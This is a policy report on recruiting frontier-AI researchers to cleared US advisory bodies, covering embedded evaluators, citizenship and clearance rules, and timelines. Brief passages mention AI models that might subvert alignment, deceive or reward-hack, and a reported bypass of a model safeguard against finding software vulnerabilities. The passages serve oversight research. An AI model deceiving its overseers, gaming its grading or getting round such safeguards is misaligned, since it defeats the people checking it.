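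METR's study of research speed at Anthropic gives some idea of how much evaluators can learn this way. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks from August 12, before the announcement, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Earlier in the year, METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with much less information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received five passages that were left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

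OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, including during training and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded to score well).

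These terms are narrower than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he thinks OpenAI chose four good organizations and deserves credit for acting voluntarily.

The agreements create a small group of people who know a lab from the inside but are not on its payroll. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, apart from free use of the company's models. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. For a government body worried about conflicts of interest, these people look much easier to appoint than lab employees.

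But the group is tiny. METR has six people at Anthropic, Apollo Research has six at OpenAI, and the other teams may add another dozen or so. METR had only about 31 staff in 2025, so a government that borrowed two or three of its embedded evaluators would noticeably weaken the outside check on the labs.

Some critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The objection matters less for an advisory body, where an evaluator would be one of many members and would not be certifying anything, but it is still a reason to ask candidates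 about their friendships with lab employees as well as any shares they hold in the labs.

Confidentiality is a more practical difficulty. A clearance allows an adviser to receive government secrets but does not release them from a promise to keep a lab's secrets. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed something and whether a finding depended on it, and Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Neither right lets an evaluator repeat the removed material to a board of officials and scientists, some of whom may invest in or work for rival companies. Unless the lab agreed to more, an embedded evaluator on the board could use what they had learned to ask better questions and warn that a claim looked doubtful, but often could not explain why.

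### How quickly the knowledge ages

METR's study offers a rough measure of how fast inside knowledge goes out of date. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, which Bot Mutiny summarized as roughly two years of past progress in a single year. Someone who left Anthropic in late 2025 would therefore have missed about as much progress by late 2026 as someone who left earlier would have in two years.

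The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and a calculation that included models from all developers gave 1.4. The estimate also measures what models can do, which is only a stand-in for how much an expert's knowledge has aged, because a model can improve a great deal through more computing power while its training method stays much the same.

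Knowledge of how a particular model behaves in tests may matter little once the lab replaces the model. Knowledge of how a company decides whether to release a model probably stays useful longer, until the company reorganizes or changes its rules. A researcher who runs many tests learns how they go wrong and what evidence to ask for, and that knowledge may stay useful longest.

Delays before a person can serve make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher leaves a lab to avoid a conflict of interest, spends three months on garden leave (a period when a departing employee is still paid but may not start another job), and then waits nine months for a clearance. These figures are invented but plausible. The researcher's knowledge would be a year old by the first classified briefing, and it would be hard to update because former colleagues may not discuss their work.

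Embedded evaluators can update their knowledge while they have access, but Transluce's visit to OpenAI is due to last six weeks and Apollo Research's four months. Current lab employees have the most up-to-date knowledge but also the most obvious conflict of interest. STIB's yearly renewals would let the Pentagon replace an AI expert who had been away from the labs too long. At JASON, however, a researcher who joined straight from a lab would soon depend on outside briefings, as its other members do.

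## Citizenship and foreign ties

Someone with the right knowledge of frontier models may be ineligible for a seat because of nationality. Many people who build and test these models grew up outside the United States, and the labs do not publish how many of them are still non-citizens.

### The citizenship rule and its exception

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in August 1995, sets the rules for access to classified information. An agency may give access only to US citizens who have passed a background investigation and whose history shows loyalty, reliability and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. The order defines employees to include consultants and contractors' staff, so it covers both JASON's consultants and the members the Pentagon appoints to STIB.

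The order has an exception for non-citizens with special expertise. If an agency has compelling reasons, it may give such a person limited access for a specific program, project or contract. The person may see only information that the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of their life. Only the agency head, or a senior official designated for the purpose, can relax these conditions.

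Government contractors, including whichever organization manages JASON, apply for this access under a federal regulation published on eCFR. Under the regulation, non-citizens can receive a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) only in "rare circumstances". The non-citizen must have unusual skills urgently needed for a particular contract, and there must be no cleared or clearable citizen readily available. An LAA does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data or communications security material. Non-citizens are also ineligible for the temporary access that some citizens get while they wait for a decision.

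Suppose a British alignment researcher joined a study of why a Pentagon AI system had failed its tests. With a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), the researcher could read a Secret report on the failures if the United States was willing to share it with Britain. They could not read an intelligence report on how a Chinese lab trains its models. A Chinese citizen with the same skills could read almost no classified material, since the United States releases hardly any to China.

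An LAA also suits a single project better than a standing seat. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, the contractor must first obtain either a written decision that the information may be released to the person's country or an export license. (DCSA is the Pentagon agency that runs most federal background investigations.) The official in charge of the program must endorse the application. The candidate then goes through the investigation normally used for Top Secret, although an LAA allows access only up to Secret. The LAA ends with the project, and any access outside its scope counts as a compromise of classified information. A non-citizen member of JASON would therefore probably need a new LAA for each classified study.

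There is little public evidence of how often anyone uses the exception. *Guidance for Employing Foreign Citizen Scientists and Engineers at Department of Defense* (Balakrishnan, Howieson and Lee, 2013) reports that the Naval Research Laboratory had hired 17 non-citizens in about ten years. None had a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), so they could do only unclassified work until they became citizens. The laboratory had never tried to get an LAA, so we can't infer from its record how often officials refuse them. The guide gives a time for only one LAA, which took about 18 months. Military organizations had to report every LAA to the Pentagon each year, so a total presumably exists, but it does not seem to be public.

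### How many researchers the rule excludes

The most frequently cited figure, about 70 percent, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) repeats it to argue that American labs depend on foreign researchers. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) and *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) make the same case with other figures. The table lists the figures by publication date, newest first, with the CSET figure placed at its original date.

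| Date and source | Share | Population | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, MacroPolo's figure in Just Security | 38% | Authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences | First degree from China |
| November 2025, Kraus | About 72% | Elite AI researchers, not only those in the US | First degree from outside the US |
| November 2025, Kraus | Roughly 70% | College-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley | Born outside the US |
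| November 2025, Kraus | A majority | People earning US doctorates in AI-related fields | Not US citizens |
| March 2025, Oschinski and colleagues | "Most" | People in the US with PhD-level AI skills | Born outside the US |
| July 2023, CSET's figure in Just Security | Roughly 70% | Leading AI researchers in the US | Born or educated outside the US |

None of these figures measures the share of frontier lab researchers who cannot get a clearance. CSET's figure combines people born abroad with people educated abroad, and some of those educated abroad have been US citizens all their lives. Nicholas Christofilos, the elevator engineer who became an early member of JASON, was born in Boston but grew up and studied in Greece. He would have counted toward the 70 percent, as would every immigrant who has since become a citizen.

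The figure for doctorates does measure citizenship, but only at graduation. Many noncitizen graduates stay and later naturalize. Oschinski and colleagues report that 87 percent of international students who finished computer science doctorates in 2017 intended to remain in the country.

A hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 30 born in the United States and 70 abroad, illustrates how much naturalization matters. This split treats CSET's whole 70 percent as foreign-born. The table gives the results if 20, 50 or 80 percent of the 70 have become US citizens. The last column shows the chance that three researchers picked at random from the 100 would all be citizens.

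| Naturalization rate (assumed) | Citizens | Non-citizens | Chance that all three are citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44 | 56 | 8% |
| 50% | 65 | 35 | 27% |
| 80% | 86 | 14 | 63% |

The true number of non-citizens could thus be far below 70, and lower still if some of the 70 are American citizens by birth who only studied abroad. Roughly half of all immigrants in the United States have naturalized, but the rate among frontier researchers may well be lower because many are young and arrived recently.

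Even at the lowest rate, 44 of the 100 are citizens, more than enough for an advisory body that wants four or five AI members. Having that many citizens to choose from also makes an LAA hard to justify, because the sponsor would have to explain why none of the 44 would do. The citizenship rule causes more trouble when a study needs particular people, such as the three who ran a certain kind of test.

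The wait for citizenship most affects people with recent training. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimated in 2013 that naturalization took from five to more than 12 years, depending on the visa and the country. For Indian and Chinese graduates in one common green-card category, it could take more than 20 years from their degree. Outstanding researchers can use a faster category, but most people must hold a green card for five years before they can apply for citizenship. A student who finished a doctorate in 2022 and got a green card in 2023 would generally have to wait until 2028 to apply, and by then much of what they knew about the models of 2026 would be out of date.

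### Relatives, property and second passports

A naturalized citizen may apply for a clearance just as a native-born citizen may, and Executive Order 12968 forbids discrimination on grounds of national origin. Ties to another country still count under the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference in SEAD 4, the directive that has governed clearance decisions since June 2017.

To assess foreign influence, officials decide whether an applicant's foreign ties create a heightened risk of manipulation or coercion. They consider relatives, friends, business partners and anyone who shares the applicant's home, as well as foreign property, bank accounts and investments. The risk depends heavily on the country. Officials rarely worry about a mother in Toronto but take one in Shanghai more seriously, because the Chinese government spies on the United States and could threaten her to put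 pressure on her child. In appeals by contractors' employees, the Pentagon's hearings office has long placed a heavy burden on applicants with close family in hostile countries.

Applicants can answer these concerns by showing that contact with a relative is rare and casual, or that nobody in the family works for the foreign government. A small apartment abroad matters less if nearly all of the applicant's wealth is in the United States. Officials also give weight to long-standing ties to the United States, such as an American spouse, children at American schools and twenty years of work in the country. A researcher who came to an American lab three years ago will have fewer of these ties. Shares in an American AI company may help show that the researcher's money is in the United States, but ethics officials will see them as a conflict of interest.

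The guideline applies to native-born Americans too. A researcher from Ohio may have married someone from Iran or have close friends in Beijing. People at frontier labs work with colleagues from many countries. Everyday office contact seldom matters, but applicants must report close and continuing ties to foreign nationals. Some applicants will have many ties to report, and investigators may need time to review them.

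Foreign preference concerns what the applicant has done. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify an applicant under SEAD 4, but applicants must disclose a foreign passport and should use their US passport to enter and leave the country. Under an older, stricter rule, which Balakrishnan and colleagues described in 2013, naturalized applicants had to be willing to give up all other citizenships. Under SEAD 4, willingness to renounce a citizenship can count in an applicant's favor if that citizenship conflicts with US security interests.

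Working for a foreign government can also raise the question of whether an applicant favors that country over the United States. That could affect an American who has worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Britain is a close ally, so the job would probably not be a serious obstacle, but the applicant would have to explain it.

The government does not appear to publish approval rates or waiting times by place of birth, so it is hard to tell whether naturalized citizens wait longer or fail more often than otherwise similar applicants. Foreign nationality can cause long delays. At the Naval Research Laboratory, one security review of a foreign researcher took five years, even though such reviews applied to people who would see nothing classified. But the case is old, and those researchers were non-citizens.

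The evidence of unequal treatment is better for people who already hold a clearance. The State Department used to bar some of its cleared diplomats from working on countries where they had family or other ties. Asian American employees complained for years that these restrictions fell heavily on them, and in 2023 the department stopped imposing the restrictions as a condition of clearance. An advisory body could have a similar problem if it kept a cleared Chinese-born member out of a study of Chinese AI, where their knowledge of the language and the researchers might be most useful.

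### The June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models

For part of June 2026, nationality determined who could use two of Anthropic's models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). DW, citing a company statement, reported that the ban included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

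Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) adds that officials believed people could bypass a safeguard against using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

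On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, as well as approved organizations and their foreign staff. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

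The letter relied in part on the deemed-export rule, a regulation of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the rule treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If exporting the technology to that country would require a license, so does releasing it to the employee.

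The deemed-export rule and the clearance rule cover different people. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* exempts green-card holders, naturalized citizens and certain protected persons, such as refugees. An Indian engineer with a green card can therefore work with export-controlled technology at a lab without a license but cannot get a security clearance. For export purposes, a Chinese-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen generally counts as Canadian, while an official deciding on an LAA would also investigate their life and family in China. The two permissions are not interchangeable, since DCSA does not accept an LAA as an export authorization.

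Many lawyers doubt that the rule covers using a model over the internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code, so the company has not released the technology. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote access to software did not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter. There is a firmer legal basis for applying the rule to lab employees who handle a model's weights directly, and they are among the people an advisory body would most like to recruit.

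The episode lasted less than three weeks, but Just Security warns that the department could do the same to any lab's future models. Citing The Information, it also reports that officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected. Even without a new order, the rules on weapons technology could exclude some researchers. US policy is to deny licenses for such technology to Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to exclude them from tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A researcher who missed those tests could become a US citizen years later and still lack experience that an advisory body needed.

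A week before the letter, the White House had offered to help labs vet their staff. NSPM-11, published as *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form security partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by October 3. The help it lists includes "assisting with personnel vetting." According to Just Security, this could solve a practical problem in California, where a company that hires an outside investigator may have to let the employee request a copy of the report. The government could keep sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation.

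Vetting of this kind would help a foreign researcher keep a job at a lab, but it would not lead to a clearance. The memorandum sets no citizenship requirement for its planned reserve of outside AI experts. Noncitizen members could advise on unclassified problems but would need a Limited Access Authorization (LAA) to see anything secret.

### The émigrés of the Manhattan Project

Foreign-born physicists working on the atomic bomb did some of the most important secret work in American history. Several were already US citizens when the Manhattan Project began in 1942. Eugene Wigner and John von Neumann naturalized in 1937, and Hans Bethe and Edward Teller in March 1941. All four would have met today's citizenship requirement for a clearance.

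Others started secret work as foreigners. Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade President Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, did not become a citizen until March 1943. Enrico Fermi was officially an enemy alien for most of 1942 and was still an Italian citizen that December, when he led the team that achieved the first nuclear chain reaction. He became a U.S. citizen in July 1944. Army intelligence had advised in 1940 against employing either man on secret work. If the government had followed that advice, it would have lost two of the people who knew most about chain reactions.

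A few scientists at Los Alamos never became American citizens. Niels Bohr was Danish, and Joseph Rotblat remained a Polish citizen. They came with the British mission, as did Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had become a British citizen in 1942. Fuchs gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, and so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York. Too few spies are known to show whether foreign-born scientists were the greater risk, but citizenship did not guarantee loyalty.

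The precedent supports making exceptions for highly talented people in an emergency, but it is less useful for a body that meets a few times a year. The Army could watch its scientists, read their mail and keep many of them at a remote site, none of which would be possible with a professor or engineer who flies home after each meeting. Most of the émigrés had also fled governments that the United States was fighting, whereas a Chinese researcher in San Francisco may have no objection to the Chinese government and may visit family in China every year.

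JASON had émigré members, but they could follow the normal route. Freeman Dyson, for example, was born in England and became a US citizen in 1957, before the group existed. Oschinski and colleagues prefer another precedent, Project Paperclip, in which the United States recruited German scientists after World War II. They propose a new version that could recruit researchers from Chinese AI labs. These recruits would know things about Chinese AI that no American adviser could, but they would also be among the hardest people to clear.

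### The case for the rule and the case for exceptions

Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty, but it is quick to check and gives officials a clear rule. A non-citizen may owe legal duties to another government and may one day return to live under it. Investigators often cannot verify ten years of someone's life in a country that will not cooperate, and if they clear the wrong person, they cannot undo the disclosure of secrets. An AI adviser could do unusual damage because they might know both a lab's methods and the government's plans for using them.

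Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, but argues that tighter cybersecurity and better vetting can reduce the risk, and that China is already close behind the United States. Just Security recommends that officials consider a person's contacts and conduct rather than nationality alone. The few people who can copy a model's weights would get the most rigorous checks, and most employees would get only light ones.

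These arguments are persuasive for letting foreign researchers work at American labs, where excluding them would deprive the country of much of its workforce, but weaker for giving them state secrets. An advisory body can usually find a citizen for each AI seat. Its members also see material that the government has judged dangerous to release, whereas most lab employees never need to handle controlled technology.

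The best candidate for an exception would be someone with rare knowledge, a narrow task at the Secret level and a home country that the United States trusts, like the British researcher studying a failed Pentagon system. For wider access, an agency head would have to use the exception in Executive Order 12968. That would be more difficult at JASON, where the contractor regulation bars any LAA holder from Top Secret and intelligence information. Consultants hired directly by an agency follow that agency's own procedures, but the Pentagon's procedures also limited access to the Secret level when Balakrishnan and colleagues reviewed them.

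## How a clearance is granted, how long it takes and what it binds a researcher to

A US citizen with no earlier clearance waits about eight months, on average, for a Top Secret decision if a contractor sponsors the application. Access to intelligence material then requires further approval. The duties of secrecy last for life, and for someone who publishes papers or builds products they may be a greater burden than the wait.

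### From the questionnaire to the secure room

The sponsor opens the clearance case. The contractor that manages JASON sponsors its members, and the Pentagon sponsors STIB members. The government pays the cost, which starts above $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests and drug use. In GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, officials estimated that this takes 3 to 10 days, plus 2 to 5 more if the agency finds a mistake. If the investigators reject the form, fixing it takes another 12.5 days on average. They rejected 2.9 percent of cases between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). (The council is the group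 of senior officials that oversees federal vetting.)

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations. In a Top Secret case, investigators interview the candidate and the candidate's relatives, friends, neighbors, employers and colleagues. Foreign business ties and similar complications lengthen the wait for a clearance.

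An adjudicator then judges the file against the 13 guidelines in SEAD 4, the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The guidelines cover matters such as debt, drinking, criminal conduct and misuse of computers, as well as the foreign ties discussed above. Most agencies decide clearances for their own employees, while DCSA decides them for the staff of Pentagon contractors. The Energy Department, whose nuclear weapons agency has also paid for JASON studies, applies the same guidelines to its own clearances, according to a Federal Register notice.

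Contractors' cases now spend the most time in adjudication. DCSA worked through a large backlog of investigations, and the finished files then created a backlog in adjudication. In March 2026 that backlog was 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret ones, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security.

Few cases end in refusal. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which handles disputes over contractors' clearances, told the committee that 98 percent of applications and reinvestigations succeed. Before refusing a clearance to a contractor's employee, the government must give its reasons in writing, and the office's lawyers review them. In one year the lawyers reviewed 1,024 such statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong. The applicant can then contest the case before a judge, which is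 slow. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00953*, Judge Foreman (2026) refused a clearance over drug use on June 10, 2026, 20 months after the person applied.

A Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to SCI. An agency or military department has to nominate the person, approve the access and hold a briefing where the person signs another secrecy agreement. At the March meeting, contractors complained that the military departments had left delays at this stage unresolved for more than a year. An Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent, and a Pentagon official promised to press the other services to copy it.

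Some intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and some SAPs also require a polygraph. The narrower test covers espionage, sabotage and secret foreign contacts, and the wider one also covers crimes, drug use and lies on the questionnaire. An adviser who works only on ordinary Pentagon studies may never have to take either.

After that, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance. This continuous vetting has almost entirely replaced reinvestigating people every few years. If a check turns up something new, such as an arrest, officials may open an inquiry. The number of these inquiries waiting at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The recruiting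 site ClearanceJobs reports that, according to contractors, an open inquiry can stop a cleared person from joining a new SAP, and there is no deadline for settling it.

### Official processing times

The government publishes several figures for how long a clearance takes, which differ by months because they cover different people and different parts of the process. Until 2026, it also left out the slowest tenth of cases. It now reports averages for all cases, which are longer but closer to what applicants experience. The table gives the latest figures of each kind, with the institute's estimates in the last row.

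| What is measured | Secret | Top Secret | Cases counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff, whole process | 197 days | 243 days | Average of all | Mid-2026 |
| Contractors' staff, whole process | 156 days | 227 days | Fastest 90% | October–December 2025 |
| Whole government, whole process | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% | January–March 2026 |
| DCSA investigations only | 57 days | 82 days | Average of all | April–June 2026 |
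| DCSA investigations only | 49 days | 67 days | Fastest 90% | April–June 2026 |
| Institute for Law & AI | Several months | Six months to over a year, with SCI | Estimate | 2025 |

The second row comes from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Only the newer average includes the slowest cases, so the row doesn't show that contractors' cases slowed by 16 days in 2026.

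The first row is the best guide for a JASON consultant. Of the 243 days, opening the case takes 20, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. STIB's members are temporary federal employees, for whom there is no separate figure. The government-wide averages probably understate the wait for STIB's members because those averages include a very large number of military recruits, a problem that ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. A 19-year-old recruit usually has fewer jobs, addresses and foreign colleagues to check than a 35-year-old researcher.

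The contractor averages fall within the institute's estimates. The government's target for the whole process is much shorter, at 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret.

Older official figures on processing times are unreliable. GAO checked 42 statistics from 2024 and found 36 of them inaccurate. DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest tenth of cases once and then average each phase over the remaining cases. It also dropped the slowest tenth separately in each phase, which made every phase look faster than it was. The error ran from 2020 through 2024, and DCSA says it has since corrected the method. Newer figures can still change after publication. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* found that the council had lowered its Secret figure for late 2025 from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change.

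### A calendar for two recruits

Suppose a body chose two new members on June 1, 2026: a professor who already holds an active TS/SCI clearance through other Pentagon work, and a frontier-lab researcher who has never had a clearance. The calendar uses the contractor averages for the researcher, with an assumed ten days for the questionnaire. It also allows 30 days for each member's SCI approval, a figure invented for this example because no official average is public.

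| Step | Professor | Lab researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the questionnaire | Not needed | June 11, 2026 |
| Investigation begins | Not needed | July 1 |
| Adjudication begins | Not needed | October 6 |
| Top Secret clearance in place | June 3, by transfer | February 9, 2027 |
| SCI access for the new work | July 3 | March 11, 2027 |

The professor could join a classified study that summer, but the researcher would wait more than nine months and miss the whole summer. If JASON still does most of its work in the summer, the researcher's first full study would start about a year after selection. At the upper end of the institute's estimates, the researcher could also miss the start of that study.

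The professor's two-day transfer applies within the Pentagon, and a clearance from another department might take weeks or months to move. A contractor's employee who has not used their access for more than 24 months needs a new clearance, though that decision may come faster than the first.

Frontier labs release new models in less time than a clearance takes. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in use by June 12, 2026, and the company released Fable 5.2 on November 9, about five months later. OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra over roughly the same period. Both newer models were out while the researcher in the example was still waiting for an adjudicator.

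A researcher who kept their lab job while waiting for a clearance would learn about new models as they appeared, but one who resigned in June to avoid a conflict of interest would join the advisory body in March without having worked on any of them.

### Past drug use

Guideline H of SEAD 4 covers illegal drugs and the misuse of prescription drugs. Tully Legal's *Understanding Guideline H Drug Involvement* quotes the stated concern that drug use casts doubt on a person's "willingness or ability to protect classified information." ClearanceJobs' *Drug Use and Its Impact on Security Clearance Eligibility* (2025) explains that officials apply federal law, so a drug purchase that was legal in California can still count against an applicant.

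Past drug use does not automatically disqualify an applicant. Applicants can argue that it was long ago, rare, or unlikely to happen again. They can also show that they have stopped, for example by avoiding the friends and settings involved. Signing a promise to abstain helps too, though according to ClearanceJobs' *How a Drug Involvement Statement of Intent Can Help Clearance Applicants* (2025), the signer must accept that any later use is grounds for losing the clearance. It also helps if the applicant has finished a treatment program, or misused a prescription only during a serious illness that is now over.

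A researcher who tried psychedelics twice, four years ago, has a reasonable case for a clearance. Federal law bars agencies from clearing current illegal drug users, which rules out a researcher who takes psychedelics every few months and plans to continue. Lying about drug use on the questionnaire is usually worse than the use itself, because it is a crime and raises a separate doubt about the applicant's honesty.

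SEAD 4 sets no number of years after which drug use stops mattering, so agencies can treat past use differently. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others disregard use from several years ago. Some agencies also grant waivers for people they badly need, but apparently without consistent rules, even within a single agency. One sponsor could therefore accept a history that another would reject, and a candidate cannot easily find out in advance.

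The evidence that Guideline H deters technologists is anecdotal. The institute argues that the guideline may disqualify or discourage candidates from places like Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. The argument is plausible but rests largely on interviews, and the institute gives no count of AI researchers who declined to apply or withdrew.

Official data cannot settle the question either, because the 98 percent success rate includes people who were already cleared and leaves out everyone who never applied. The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting in general. But in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for the previous quarter, the council admitted that it had only anecdotal feedback about applicants' experience. It plans to start surveying applicants in December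 2027, but the survey will still miss those who never apply.

### What a cleared researcher agrees to

The nondisclosure agreement has no end date. A researcher who spends two years on an advisory body must still keep its secrets after the clearance has lapsed, even if a newspaper has printed them. Breaking the agreement can lead to prosecution, and the government can claim any money the researcher earns from the disclosure.

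People with SCI access must also submit any writing that might contain SCI, or that describes activities related to it, for government review before they show it to anyone without clearance, including publishers and coauthors. This applies to books, papers, talks and even novels. Under the standard SCI agreement, the government agrees to respond within 30 working days, or about six weeks.

Courts have enforced promises to submit writing for review before publication. In 1977, Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim that the book contained any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made Snepp hand over the profits.

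A six-week review is hard to fit into machine learning publishing, because the reviewer needs a finished text and researchers often revise a paper until hours before a conference deadline. Coauthors may not know why one of them has asked for a delay. A paper unrelated to the researcher's cleared work needs no review, but it can be hard to tell what is unrelated. For example, someone who has advised on how foreign agencies attack AI models may have to submit every later paper on model security.

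JASON's professors have long combined classified studies with university careers, so many academics evidently accept these rules. But a physicist who spent the summer on missile sensors could return to unrelated research in the fall, while an alignment researcher's classified work would probably be much closer to their ordinary research. Their classified work would also earn them little academic credit, since most colleagues could not read it.

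For someone who builds products, the main drawback is knowing things they cannot use. A lab engineer might learn in a classified briefing that a foreign group can strip the safeguards from a certain kind of model. If a colleague then proposes releasing a model with that weakness, the engineer cannot explain the danger, and even an unexplained objection might give something away. The engineer could ask the government to warn the lab officially. They could also stay out of the decision, but colleagues would soon notice which decisions they stayed out of.

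Cleared people must also report most private foreign travel in advance, and many need approval for it. They must report new foreign bank accounts and close, continuing contacts with foreign nationals. An AI researcher who attends several conferences abroad each year will often have to file these reports, which is more a nuisance than a serious obstacle, although an agency can object to a trip.

Classified work happens only in approved rooms, without personal phones or laptops, and the notes stay there. A researcher who lives far from such a room has to travel to read even one document. A university or company that wants its own room should expect to wait 12 to 18 months for approval, according to the contractors at the March 2026 meeting. Congress has authorized a pilot program that lets universities and small contractors rent classified facilities and computer systems instead of building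 them. Even so, people used to running experiments on a lab's computers may be able to do little in a secure room besides read and talk.

### Interim clearances

An agency can grant an interim clearance if an initial review finds no problems, and finish the full investigation later. Experts told the institute that this can save several months. But some agencies rarely grant interim clearances, and others limit what the holder may do so tightly that the clearance is of little use. An interim clearance also seldom gives access to SCI.

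The government has better figures for preliminary determinations, which let new workers start before vetting is complete. In the spring of 2026, agencies took an average of 24 days to reach one for Top Secret positions and 11 days for Secret positions. About 80 percent of new workers started this way. These figures are shaky, since only about half of agencies reported data in the previous quarter and the council cannot audit what they report. They are also less relevant to an advisory body, because an employee can do unclassified work while waiting for full access, but an adviser recruited for a classified study may have nothing to do.

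An interim clearance poses a security risk because its holder sees secrets before investigators have talked to anyone who knows the person, so a refusal may come too late. Since 98 percent of cases succeed, such refusals should be uncommon, and *US Tech Force*, also from LawAI, suggests that agencies may overestimate the risk. A low failure rate is less reassuring for the most sensitive material, where one mistake could do great damage. Interim clearances are probably best used for Secret-level studies that cannot wait for the full process.

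### Transfers between agencies

Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances. Within the Pentagon, a transfer takes up to two days. The institute reports that elsewhere it can take weeks or months, even when the old clearance is higher than the new work requires. Contractors' staff may face longer delays than federal employees. GAO concluded in 2024 that the government lacked reliable data on how often agencies accept each other's decisions, so there is no good average for a body that draws members from several departments. Intelligence officials are building a shared system to speed up transfers.

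An agency that automatically accepts another agency's clearance also accepts that agency's judgment about risk. If it tolerates almost no past drug use, it might take on someone it would have refused. The original investigation may also be years old. Continuous vetting partly addresses this, since it should catch a recent arrest or bankruptcy, but it does not replace a polygraph if the new agency requires one and the old agency did not.

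### Expedited handling

No law prevents the government from clearing someone quickly. LawAI reports that some political appointees have received clearances in weeks or even days, while an average new hire waits two to six months or more. It cites *Unit X*, a 2024 book about the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which describes waits shrinking from months to days once officials know that the head of their agency cares about a case. An advisory body that wants three or four AI researchers could plausibly get them cleared this quickly if the defense secretary asked for it.

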